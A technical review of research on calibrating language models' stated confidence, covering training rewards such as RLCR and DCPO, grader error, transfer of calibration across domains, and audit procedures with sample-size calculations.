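Most of the improvement came from the reward. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip its discussion of what might be wrong, the error on the untrained sets rose from 0.21 to 0.26. Adding such a discussion to the correctness-only model lowered its error only from 0.46 to 0.39. A developer therefore can't expect much from prompting an overconfident model to reflect on its doubts.

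### Later methods

Researchers proposed several changes to RLCR in 2026. One of them, DCPO, rewards the answer and the confidence separately. It was developed by Ma and colleagues, who had measured how training on correctness alone raises confidence. According to *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), DCPO's confidence reward is the negative of the absolute difference between the model's stated confidence and a target. The target combines the model's success rate on the question with whether this particular attempt was right.

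Tan and colleagues object that this reward isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model solves a question in 62% of its attempts and the target weights both parts equally. The target is then 81% for right attempts and 31% for wrong ones. If the model can't tell which attempts are right, it gets the highest average reward by always stating 81%, because the average absolute distance is smallest at the more common target. With squared distance, it would do best by stating 62%.

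A different problem affects all methods that reward a written number. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three open models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers before this training began. Reinforcement learning can reward only the figures a model actually tries. In a simplified version of the training, the push towards a given figure is

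$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J),$$

where $\pi_i$ is how often the model states the figure, $u_i$ is its expected reward and $J$ is the average reward over all figures. Suppose a model in domain B otherwise always states 90%. If it tries 62% once in a thousand answers, the push towards 62% is about 160 times weaker than if it tried 62% once in five.

This may explain why confidence doesn't fall enough on harder material. After RLCR training on mathematics, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on MATH500, an easier set of mathematics problems, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

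Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, is a stage of supervised training before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each attempt gets a confidence target calculated as in the 81% and 31% example. Developers then train the model on equal numbers of examples at each target, so that it learns to state low confidence as well as high. The model learns confidence figures from both right and wrong answers, but it learns to imitate the reasoning only in the right ones.

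The table shows calibration error, in percentage points, for Qwen3-8B trained on mathematics. Each figure is an average over eight benchmarks. The Rewarding Doubt method trains confidence separately, after training for correctness has finished.

| Training | Mathematics | Mathematics, with CalibSFT first | Other subjects (untrained) | Other subjects, with CalibSFT first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 31.5 | – | 51.5 | – |
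| RLCR | 14.5 | 8.6 | 31.2 | 18.2 |
| DCPO | 12.2 | 10.4 | 32.4 | 17.3 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 16.9 | 14.3 | 24.0 | 18.9 |

CalibSFT improved every method, and the gain was larger on the untrained subjects. It also made the model's average confidence on each benchmark correspond more closely to its accuracy. For RLCR, the correlation between the two rose from 0.51 to 0.73 across the untrained subjects. But calibration error on those subjects stayed above 17 points for all three methods.

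Fan and colleagues reserve two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and use the tokens' relative probability as the model's confidence instead of having the model write a number. This probability can take any value between 0 and 1, and the training algorithm can adjust it directly instead of waiting for the model to generate a better number.

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, train a small separate network, CoCal, to predict from the language model's internal activations whether the model's answer is right. CoCal learns from the attempts the model makes during reinforcement learning, including early mistakes that become rare as the model improves. On mathematics, the only subject used in training, CoCal was about as well calibrated as RLCR (errors of 0.096 and 0.105). On five sets of factual questions, the version of CoCal that performed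 best there had an error of 0.104, compared with 0.354 for RLCR and 0.483 for DCPO.

CoCal needs access to the model's activations. It also doesn't change the confidence the model states, so a company would have to show users CoCal's figure or pass it to the model before the model writes its answer.

Results differ on whether RLCR makes answers less accurate. Ni and colleagues found that it left Qwen3-8B 9.9 points less accurate on mathematics than training for correctness alone. Wang and colleagues, using the same model and the same collection of training problems, found that RLCR left the model 1.2 points more accurate. The training set-ups and benchmarks differed, so a developer should check accuracy as well as calibration after adopting RLCR.

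*Prospective Hindsight* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains a model without a confidence reward. Before a grader scores each answer, the model predicts whether it will pass. If the prediction is wrong, that answer counts more in training, by default twice as much. By the end of training, when the model predicted that its answer to a science question would pass, it was wrong 24% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary method. On tasks using software tools, the rates were 34% and 41%, but giving extra weight to randomly chosen answers achieved 36%, so most of that improvement may not come from using the model's predictions.

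### What a model learns about its own accuracy

These results don't explain why confidence improves so much less in untrained domains. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, looked for the signal a model uses to predict whether it will answer correctly. They trained ten open models to estimate their probability of getting a multiple-choice question right before answering it. The questions covered academic subjects (MMLU-Pro), medicine (MedMCQA) and arithmetic. The researchers split each collection by topic, so a model trained on most medical topics might be tested on one it hadn't been trained on, such as ophthalmology.

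They compared each prediction with the model's accuracy on the question and with its *output consistency*, which they calculated from the probabilities $p$ the model gave the $M$ options:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\ln M}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j \ln p_j.$$

Consistency is 0 if the model is equally likely to pick any option and 1 if it always picks the same one. Consistency and accuracy differ most when a model repeats the same mistake. If a model gives 97% probability to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, its accuracy on that question is 1% but its consistency is 0.88.

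Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation averaged 0.73 on the held-out topics. Part of that gain may come from a change in how confidence was measured, since the researchers asked the models for a written number before training and read their internal activations afterwards.

After training, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence on held-out medical topics correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the chance level, although it did worse than that on many questions because it repeatedly chose the same wrong option. On held-out arithmetic, its confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

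Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to distance from the training questions. The held-out arithmetic questions closely resembled those used in training, while ophthalmology is a separate topic. When they tested the arithmetic-trained models on medicine and academic subjects, confidence also followed consistency more closely than it did accuracy. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence was closer to consistency and further from accuracy on questions more distant from the training questions, with a correlation of 0.49.

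The models therefore seem to learn to gauge how settled an answer is, which they can do for any question, and to estimate how often they are right on a particular kind of question. Only the first skill carries over to a new domain, because the models have no record there of how often they are right. In a domain without graded answers, this kind of training should help a model detect an unsettled answer but not a mistake it makes every time.

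How much that matters depends on how consistent the model's mistakes are. In *Popular but Wrong*, models repeated their wrong answers about films, songs and basketball players about 30% of the time, so checking whether repeated answers agree would reveal many of those errors. It would reveal fewer where the training text repeats a misconception.

In *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) report a result that fits this account. They asked GPT-4.1-mini the same questions repeatedly and measured how often it was right at each level of consistency. They then trained it to state those accuracy figures as its confidence. After the model was trained on academic questions, school mathematics and trivia together, its calibration error on new questions from the same sets fell from between 0.42 and 0.75 to between 0.04 and 0.08. On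 legal and medical questions, which were not used in training, the error fell only from 0.33 to 0.20 and from 0.23 to 0.18, respectively. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, it rose from 0.10 to 0.18, though the increase was not statistically significant.

Yax and colleagues studied only fairly small models that answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, so larger models that reason at length might do better. But *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested a different signal, also suggests caution. It used models' internal activations to predict how confident the models would be later, and what the predictors learned did not transfer reliably between factual recall, logic and mathematics.

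A simple correction can transfer between datasets if the model errs in the same direction on both. Yeh and colleagues fitted a Platt curve on each of three datasets and applied it to the other two, and calibration improved in every pairing. A curve from another dataset sometimes worked better than one fitted on the target dataset, because the model's bias on the target dataset was too weak to learn from. Improved calibration may still not be good enough for a particular use, as Terven and colleagues found with their curve from TriviaQA.

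### When the grader is wrong

All these methods treat the grader's verdict as the truth. Tan and colleagues warn that errors in grading may affect the confidence a model learns. A simple calculation shows how. Suppose a grader accepts 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and the model is right 60% of the time. The grader then accepts

$$0.60 \times 0.95 + 0.40 \times 0.30 = 0.69$$

of the answers. A reward such as RLCR's is highest when stated confidence matches the rate of acceptance, so the model learns to state 69%.

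The same grader causes more overconfidence where the model is less accurate:

| Model is right | Grader accepts, so the model learns to state | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88.5% | −1.5 points |
| 60% | 69% | 9 points |
| 30% | 49.5% | 19.5 points |
| 10% | 36.5% | 26.5 points |

Lenient grading can therefore produce the pattern this training is supposed to remove, even if the grader is equally good in every domain. In practice, graders are probably worse in weaker domains. Kang and colleagues trained a reward model on another model's answers, many of which it lacked the knowledge to check. The reward model overrated answers more on less familiar subjects. If the grader in the example accepted 50% of wrong answers instead of 30%, the model would learn to state 77% confidence.

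More verdicts from the same grader wouldn't help, because they would only confirm the 69%. Anyone who tested the model with that grader would also find it perfectly calibrated.

A developer can undo the error if experts have checked how often the grader is wrong. If $s$ is the share of right answers it accepts, $f$ the share of wrong ones and $c$ the learned confidence, the corrected figure is

$$a = \frac{c - f}{s - f} = \frac{0.69 - 0.30}{0.95 - 0.30} = 0.60.$$

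The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of $s$ and $f$. If experts look at 100 wrong answers, their estimate of $f$ could easily be 5 points off, which would put the corrected figure anywhere between 57% and 63%. The formula also assumes that the grader is equally lenient towards all wrong answers in the domain. If it mainly accepts fluent ones, the model will remain overconfident in its fluent answers.

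### Grading answers from weak domains

The most direct remedy is to have experts grade some of the model's answers in the weak domain and include those grades in the confidence training. Existing experiments support this indirectly. Yax and colleagues found that confidence tracks accuracy on questions similar to those used in training, and Steyvers and colleagues found that training on three subjects at once worked about as well on each as training on that subject alone. A developer can therefore add a domain without expecting to harm the others. But all the subjects in these studies had thousands of questions with known answers, and none of the studies tested how much a few hundred expert grades would help in a domain that previously had no graded answers.

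Because the effect is local, the sample should come from the questions users ask in that domain. Experts should also look closely at answers the model repeats every time, since consistency can't reveal mistakes in them. If the developer includes more of these answers, the sample's accuracy no longer represents the whole domain, so measuring the domain's accuracy requires a separate random sample.

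Graded answers can also improve the reward model. Kang and colleagues proposed a *conservative reward model*, which gives low scores to answers it can't judge. They had Llama 2 7B write biographies and plot summaries, scored them with an automatic fact-checker, and trained a reward model on the results. The reward model was also built from Llama 2 7B, so the subjects unfamiliar to it were ones on which the writing model had made many mistakes. It therefore learned to associate unfamiliar subjects with low scores.

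The table shows the share of claims that were true in texts written by models trained in different ways. The standard reward model learned from GPT-3.5's texts, which the same fact-checker had scored.

| Training | Biographies | Plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating reference texts | 47% | 45% |
| Standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

Training with the conservative reward model led to fewer false facts than training with the standard one, without noticeably reducing true ones. On unfamiliar subjects, the trained model gave vaguer answers, such as calling an obscure programme "a series of short films featuring puppets" instead of inventing a plot. The experiment shows that this method can make a model more cautious where its knowledge is weak, although it didn't measure stated confidence. The standard reward model's scores for unfamiliar subjects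 were much too high and the conservative one corrected them, so the result doesn't support lowering an estimate that is already well measured.

### Using a supervision rating as an input

A developer could also give the confidence predictor a rating of how well the model was taught the domain, alongside the model's activations or its initial confidence. The predictor might then learn that answers given with 90% confidence in a weakly supervised domain are right something like 62% of the time. This is still a proposal, and the closest tested version is the small network in *Popular but Wrong*, which used counts of Wikipedia pages. Those counts barely helped for the most obscure subjects.

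The main obstacle is that a predictor can learn what a low rating means only from graded answers in domains with low ratings. If all its training examples come from well-supervised domains, the rating hardly varies and the predictor can't learn how to use it. Grades collected for evaluation could supply the missing examples, provided they come from many different domains. Ten thousand grades from two domains would still allow only one comparison between a high rating and a low one, and any difference between those domains might have another cause.

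To find out whether the rating helps, the developer should leave out one whole domain at a time, train on the rest, and compare the Brier score on the omitted domain with and without the rating. If the rating doesn't improve the score, the developer should leave the rating out of the predictor.

### A fallback discount

Until a domain has graders, a developer could subtract a fixed amount from the model's confidence there. None of these studies tested this, but Ni and colleagues' results for RLCR allow a rough test. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on five sets of factual questions, where its confidence exceeded its accuracy by an average of 30.7 points. The last column shows the gap that would remain on each set after subtracting that average.

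| Question set | Right | Average stated confidence | Gap | Gap after the discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 30.6% | 57.0% | 26.4 points | −4.3 points |
| WebQuestions | 56.1% | 89.8% | 33.7 points | 3.0 points |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 33.8% | 60.3% | 26.5 points | −4.2 points |
| MuSiQue | 13.4% | 32.3% | 18.9 points | −11.8 points |
| PopQA | 22.2% | 70.2% | 48.0 points | 17.3 points |

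The discount would bring average confidence much closer to accuracy on all five sets, but this overstates how well it works, because its size comes from the same data. If the developer had set the discount for PopQA from the other four sets, it would have been 26.4 points, leaving the model 21.6 points overconfident on obscure facts.

The right discount also depends on how the developer trained the model's confidence. On WebQuestions, the version of CoCal with the lowest average error across the five sets gave an average confidence of 44%, while the model was right 57% of the time. Subtracting 30.7 points would lower that confidence to 13%. A developer who switches from RLCR to CoCal must therefore measure the discount again, and may not need one.

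Tan and colleagues tested a way to build caution into the reward. One of their rewards gives $c$ for a right answer and $c + \ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one, where $c$ is the model's stated confidence. A model with a 62% chance of being right still gets the highest expected reward by stating 62%, but it loses about twice as much by overstating by 20 points as by understating by 20. Models trained with rewards of this kind tended to be less overconfident. They didn't vary the reward by domain, but a developer could use the more cautious reward in domains where feedback is weak.

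That caution can lower accuracy. The small Qwen model trained with this reward solved 33% of the easy problems in one mathematics set, compared with 53% after training for correctness alone. On HotpotQA's easy questions, accuracy fell by less than 2 points. A developer who uses such a reward in a weak domain needs graded answers from that domain to check whether accuracy has fallen there, and could use the same answers to measure the model's confidence directly.

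## Testing the behaviour where right answers are scarce

Calibration is hardest to check in the domains where it is most in doubt, because the obstacles to gathering good training data also hamper testing. *Less Data Approximates More* (Ma, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains why good data is scarce in fields such as medicine, finance and cybersecurity. Confidentiality and legal liability restrict data collection, experts are expensive, and institutions with different practices label the same case differently.

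Testing a model takes far fewer graded answers than training it. Damani and colleagues trained their model on 20,000 questions, while a few dozen graded answers can reveal a large gap between confidence and accuracy in one domain. A developer with too few graded answers to train on medieval land law may still have enough to test on it.

### An audit procedure

1. List the domains and rate the supervision strength of each before seeing any results. An auditor who draws the boundaries afterwards can fit them around whatever the model got wrong.
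2. Keep whole domains out of calibration training, including some with strong supervision. If all the omitted domains are weakly supervised, poor calibration there could come from either the weak feedback or the omission.
3. Sample questions at random from those users ask in each domain.
4. Record each answer, its stated confidence, and any hedge or refusal. After a refusal, ask for the model's best guess.
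5. Remove confidence figures and hedges before the graders see the answers, because people tend to favour replies that sound sure.
6. For each domain, report the number of graded answers, accuracy, average confidence, coverage and AUROC.

Step 4 is easy to get wrong. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models under a preregistered plan. They dropped replies they couldn't parse, along with 54 cases in which a model hedged with words like "maybe", because the plan had no rule for scoring hedges. They then kept only the questions that every model had answered successfully, which left 86 of 230 logic questions. This allows a fair comparison between models, but an audit of hedging would need to keep the hedged replies, because they are the behaviour it tests.

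### How many answers to grade

If a share $a$ of $n$ randomly chosen answers is right, the 95% margin of error is about $1.96\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$.

| Graded answers | Margin at 90% accuracy | Margin at 62% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12 points | 19 points |
| 100 | 6 points | 10 points |
| 400 | 3 points | 5 points |

The formula is unreliable for small samples with few mistakes. If all 25 answers are right, it gives a margin of zero, but a model with 89% accuracy would get 25 out of 25 about one time in twenty.

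The number of answers an auditor needs depends on how large a gap between stated confidence and accuracy they want to detect. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on every answer, and the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting overconfidence at the usual 5% significance level. If the model is right 62% of the time, the auditor needs about 13 answers. At 80% accuracy they need about 85, and at 85% about 315. A small panel of experts can therefore find the domains where the model is most overconfident with few answers, but can't show that a domain is well calibrated.

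Measuring discrimination requires more graded answers, because the sample must include enough wrong ones. At 90% accuracy, 100 graded answers include only about ten wrong ones, so a measured AUROC of 0.75 has a margin of error of roughly 0.15 either way.

These figures assume independent answers, and 100 questions that depend on only 20 tax rules may provide little more information than 20 independent questions. Testing many domains also produces false alarms. If ten domains are perfectly calibrated and each is tested at the 5% significance level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look miscalibrated, so the auditor should retest any that do on new questions.

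### Where the grades can come from

A panel of experts can grade almost any question that has a right answer, and an auditor can estimate how noisy the grades are from how often the experts disagree. Suppose three experts mark each answer right or wrong, and any two of them agree 71.4% of the time, as the experts who compared research reports did. If they are equally skilled and make independent mistakes, each is right about 83% of the time and the majority about 92%. A model that is right 90% of the time would then appear right only 84% of the time, so the auditor has to correct for the panel's errors before calling the model overconfident. If the experts share a misconception, they will agree more often and the correction will be too small.

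An auditor could also use questions whose answers will be known later. They could ask the model how a tax tribunal will rule in 100 pending cases, then check its answers against the decisions. The rulings can't have been in the training data, and nobody has to pay a panel. But the developer may have replaced the model before the tribunal rules. Disputed cases are also harder than most of the questions users ask, so the results measure calibration on disputes rather than on tax law as a whole.

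Only a few subjects have data from which an evaluator can calculate the probability that an answer is right. Michael and colleagues told models a person's sex and current age, then asked them to guess the person's age at death and give the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The researchers calculated the true chance from US life tables. This lets an evaluator compare stated confidence with the correct figure on a single question, instead of averaging over hundreds of outcomes.

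Questions about facts that are hard to find but easy to check cost less to grade. A clerk with the right page of a government gazette can confirm a registration threshold without knowing any tax law. These questions can also take the same form in every domain. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) uses the template "Name one X that satisfies Y" in six domains, so differences in phrasing don't explain why some domains are harder. But such questions test only the part of a domain that somebody has written down. A model might know every threshold and still misjudge whether a payment counts as turnover. An auditor could use checkable facts for most of the sample and save the experts for questions of judgement.

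Automatic graders are cheaper still, but they need checking too. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) graded trivia answers from four models by matching them against lists of accepted answers. A comparison with 1,200 human verdicts showed that the automatic grader had missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's, because it didn't recognise right answers inside longer sentences. Correcting this raised the models' measured accuracy by between 2.7 and 13.3 points. It also overturned a main result of the paper's earlier versions, that less accurate models had more informative confidence. With the corrected grades, this pattern was no longer exact on the trivia questions and disappeared on a second question set.

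### Calibration without ground truth

Several methods are meant to calibrate a model without any graded answers from the domain. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that none can succeed without further assumptions. Two domains could look identical until someone grades the answers, even if the model's accuracy is 25% in one and 75% in the other. A method that uses only ungraded answers has to produce the same confidence in both, so it will be off by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

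*Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the developer has a second model that is weaker but well calibrated. In the paper's example, the weaker model always gives an event a 50% chance. The stronger one gives it 10% in half of the cases and 70% in the other half, which averages 40%. If the weaker model is calibrated, the event happens in half of all cases, so the stronger model must be miscalibrated. The method makes the smallest change to the stronger model's forecasts that removes the contradiction, which here means raising 10% to 20% and 70% to 80%. This lowers the Brier score by 0.01 whatever the true rates in the two halves, provided they average 50%.

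Kong and colleagues used pretrained models as the references for their instruction-tuned versions. The table shows calibration error on two multiple-choice tests. The last column shows the results for temperature scaling, a one-parameter correction that does need graded answers.

| Model and test | Reference model | Tuned model | After correction without grades | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
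| Qwen3-8B, academic subjects | 0.031 | 0.127 | 0.035 | 0.043 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, academic subjects | 0.021 | 0.253 | 0.134 | 0.036 |
| Ministral-3-8B, academic subjects | 0.053 | 0.166 | 0.022 | 0.045 |
| Qwen3-8B, common sense | 0.061 | 0.136 | 0.064 | 0.027 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, common sense | 0.036 | 0.210 | 0.105 | 0.047 |
| Ministral-3-8B, common sense | 0.135 | 0.169 | 0.057 | 0.111 |

The correction worked in every case, and in half of them it beat the method that used grades. But these domains have plenty of known answers, so the researchers could confirm that the pretrained models were better calibrated. In a weakly supervised domain, nobody knows whether the pretrained model is better calibrated. If the tuned model states 90% in domain B but is right 62% of the time, and the reference model also states 90%, the method changes nothing because the two models agree. Kong and colleagues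 suggest checking the reference model on a small graded sample. They add that the method may be computationally infeasible for open-ended answers.

Penso takes another approach, estimating an image classifier's accuracy in an ungraded domain from its accuracy in a graded one and a measure of how much the two domains differ. This method assumes something about how accuracy falls as domains differ more, instead of about a reference model.

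### Whether a correction carries over

A developer who has no graded answers in one domain might borrow a calibration map from another. Yeh and colleagues had encouraging results with RALC, their system that rewrites answers so the hedges match a corrected confidence. When they measured confidence by how often 20 sampled answers agreed, maps fitted on one question set reduced calibration error on the other two by 30% to 62%. Maps fitted on the same set reduced it by 45% to 59%. But the models were overconfident on all three sets, by 18 to 33 points on average, so any map that lowered confidence was likely to help.

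Afrin and Shihab tested transfer between more varied domains, including mathematics, programming, summarisation and trivia. They asked eight small open models for the probability that another model's answer was right, so the study did not test models' confidence in their own answers. In each of 448 trials, they fitted corrections on one domain and tested them on another. The table shows the average change in Brier score, where a negative change is an improvement, and how often the correction made the score worse.

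| Correction | Fitted on | Change in Brier score | Made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling (two parameters) | One other domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling (one parameter) | One other domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling | All seven other domains | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt scaling | 16 answers from the same domain | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 answers from the same domain | −0.171 | 9% |

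Using 16 graded answers from the right domain did slightly better than using grades from seven other domains, and caused harm about half as often. These improvements were over a poor baseline. The uncorrected score averaged 0.414, worse than the 0.25 that stating 50% for every answer would have scored. Temperature scaling fitted on another domain brought the average down only to 0.267, so much of the benefit came from making extreme confidence less extreme. The two-parameter map did badly partly because each domain supplied only 24 answers for fitting.

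Corrections borrowed from another domain did more harm when a model's original confidence was better. For four newer models, Platt scaling fitted on another domain worsened the score in 55% of trials. It worsened Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score by 0.052, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 answers from the right domain improved it by 0.052. Afrin and Shihab consider this trend suggestive rather than established because they tested only one frontier model.

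*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that maps fitted on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, improved calibration on a harder version of the set, but maps fitted on the harder version generally worsened calibration on GSM8K. A likely reason is that a map fitted on hard questions lowers confidence too much on easy ones, while a map fitted on easy questions lowers it too little on hard ones, which still helps. If so, a correction fitted on a well-supervised domain will probably leave some overconfidence in a weakly supervised one.

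Two domains can have similar accuracy and still need different calibration maps. Suppose a model states 25% confidence on half of its answers and 75% on the rest. In one domain, those figures match how often it is right. In another, the answers it gave 25% are right 75% of the time, and vice versa. Accuracy is 50% in both domains, but the model is perfectly calibrated in the first and 50 points off on every answer in the second. In Afrin and Shihab's main experiment, the difference in accuracy between two domains was only weakly correlated (0.25) with how much Platt scaling helped or harmed, and the correlation fell to 0.09 when another model wrote the answers.

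Thresholds for abstaining may transfer worse than maps. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a model answered 28.8% of a school science test with a threshold set on academic questions, versus 69.5% with a threshold set on that test. When a threshold set on one trivia collection was applied to another, the model answered nothing. The paper concludes that the collections are incompatible, but the model also answered nothing with a threshold set on graded answers from the second collection, so there may be another cause.

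### Signs of failure

A model may learn to hedge whenever a question mentions tax, even if the answer is obvious. An auditor can test for this by putting the same problem in two settings. One version asks for a company's taxable turnover, given 31,400 in the first half of the year and 12,900 in the second, and the other uses the same figures to ask how many loaves a bakery sold. If confidence drops in the tax version but accuracy doesn't, the model is reacting to the tax wording.

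Related experiments suggest that such effects occur. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) varied the subject matter of tasks in which models described how likely an event was. This shifted calibration in most models, though in no consistent pattern, and had little effect on GPT-5.4. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) asked three older models to answer as an expert, as a layman, or as people of different races, genders and ages. The models' confidence changed in line with stereotypes, but their accuracy stayed the same.

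A blanket discount, which lowers confidence in every answer in a domain by the same amount, can correct the average without helping anyone see which answers are wrong. Comparing AUROC within the domain before and after the change tests for this. When Yeh and colleagues based RALC's hedges on how confident the original wording sounded, calibration error on a reading-comprehension set fell by 43%, but AUROC went from 0.498 to 0.488, no better than chance. Pooling the domains would hide this. In the example with 88% confidence in A and 62% in B, the pooled AUROC is 0.59, although it is exactly 0.5 within each domain.

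Discounting confidence can also lead to worse decisions. Afrin and Shihab used a fixed rule that accepted any answer with at least 50% confidence. Applying a Platt map fitted on the other domains cut the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37% and raised the expected cost from 0.507 to 0.728. A developer who changes the confidence scale also has to reconsider the threshold.

How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones may itself depend on the domain. Cacioli measured the share of the uncertainty about correctness that a model's confidence removes,

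$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\,\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})},$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty before seeing the confidence and $I$ is the reduction from seeing it. The share was lowest in science and technology for all four models. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, treats it as an open question whether models monitor themselves through one general mechanism or separate ones for each domain. Until that is settled, a good AUROC in one domain is weak evidence about another.

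A model can look accurate by refusing most questions, including ones it would have answered correctly. The best guesses collected in step 4 of the audit show how many right answers it withheld. With the threshold at 80%, Model X from the earlier comparison abstained on 30 of 100 questions, and 12 of its 30 guesses on those questions were right. It therefore withheld 12 of the 62 right answers it could have given. This was reasonable because the guesses were only 40% accurate, well below the threshold. If 27 of the 30 had been right, the model would have been abstaining too much.

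The auditor should also look for the opposite failure by including questions on which the model should not commit to an answer. Abdallah and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions where "None of the above" was correct. The models chose it 11% of the time and the most famous name 34% of the time.

A good average can hide bad results in some domains, so the auditor should report every domain separately. An average is still useful if each domain counts equally, as in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, because the easy domains then don't dominate, but the auditor should report the worst domain as well. Results for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks in steps, should also be split by stage. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and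 found overconfidence late in the tasks that didn't show up when they pooled all the stages.

A model trained against a lenient grader will look well calibrated when that grader scores it, so the auditor needs verdicts from people or programs that had no part in training. If the model's confidence matches the training grader's acceptance rate but exceeds the independent graders' rate, the model has learned to predict the training grader. The auditor can also rewrite some right answers both as a single phrase and as a full paragraph. A grader that accepts one version and rejects the other is scoring length, as Cacioli's program did.

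### Paired questions

An audit that finds a model more overconfident in weakly supervised domains wouldn't prove that weak supervision was the cause, because the questions there may just be harder. In the life-table experiment, models stated 34.2% confidence on average that their guesses were within one year, when the true chance was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the true chance was 92.0%. The subject and wording were the same throughout, so difficulty alone turned overconfidence of about 25 points into underconfidence of about 12. The effect was much smaller in the five reasoning models than in the six chat models, though still present.

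A fairer test compares equally hard questions from a strong domain and a weak one. The evaluator asks the model each question 20 times and pairs questions on which it succeeds equally often. For each pair, let $c$ be average stated confidence and $a$ be accuracy, and calculate

$$D = (c_{\text{weak}} - a_{\text{weak}}) - (c_{\text{strong}} - a_{\text{strong}}).$$

If $D$ averages zero, difficulty explains the whole difference in overconfidence between the domains. If the average is positive, the model is more overconfident in the weak domain than difficulty can explain, and a supervision rating would help predict its errors. If the average is negative, the model is less overconfident in the weak domain than in the strong one, though it may still be overconfident in both. If $D$ typically varies by 35 points from pair to pair, 200 pairs give a margin of error of about 5 points.

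The evaluator shouldn't use the same attempts to match questions and to measure accuracy. Suppose average accuracy is 88% in the strong domain and 62% in the weak one, and each average gets as much weight as ten attempts at a question. If the model gets a question right in 7 of 10 attempts, its estimated success rate on that question is 79% in the strong domain and 66% in the weak one, because it was probably unlucky in the strong domain and lucky in the weak one. Two questions with the same score would therefore look matched even though their estimated success rates differ by 13 points. Using ten attempts for matching and the other ten for measuring accuracy keeps this gap from being mistaken for overconfidence.

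Even a clear result wouldn't prove that feedback was the cause, since the domains also differ in how much pretraining text covers them. A developer who controls the training can check this by giving one copy of a model feedback on domain A and another copy feedback on domain B, then testing both copies on both domains. Each domain is then tested once with feedback and once without, so other differences between the domains cancel out.

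None of the experiments described so far made this comparison at matched difficulty. Fan and colleagues came close to the two-copy design by training models on mathematics or code and testing each on the other subject. On code questions, models trained with RLCR matched the calibration error of Fan and colleagues' own method when the training data was code, but not when it was mathematics. However, the study compared training methods, not questions of equal difficulty.

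Ni and colleagues came closer to the paired design, but they studied exposure in text instead of feedback. They looked only at wrong answers, which roughly holds the outcome fixed. For films and songs, all six models tended to be more confident in a wrong answer when it shared more Wikipedia pages with the question's subject, even after accounting for the other measures of popularity. The correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.50 for films and from 0.14 to 0.66 for songs, but were close to zero or slightly negative for basketball players. For films, the popularity of the subject itself mattered much less, with no correlation above 0.06. Testing whether ratings and automatic checks have a similar effect would require the two-copy experiment.
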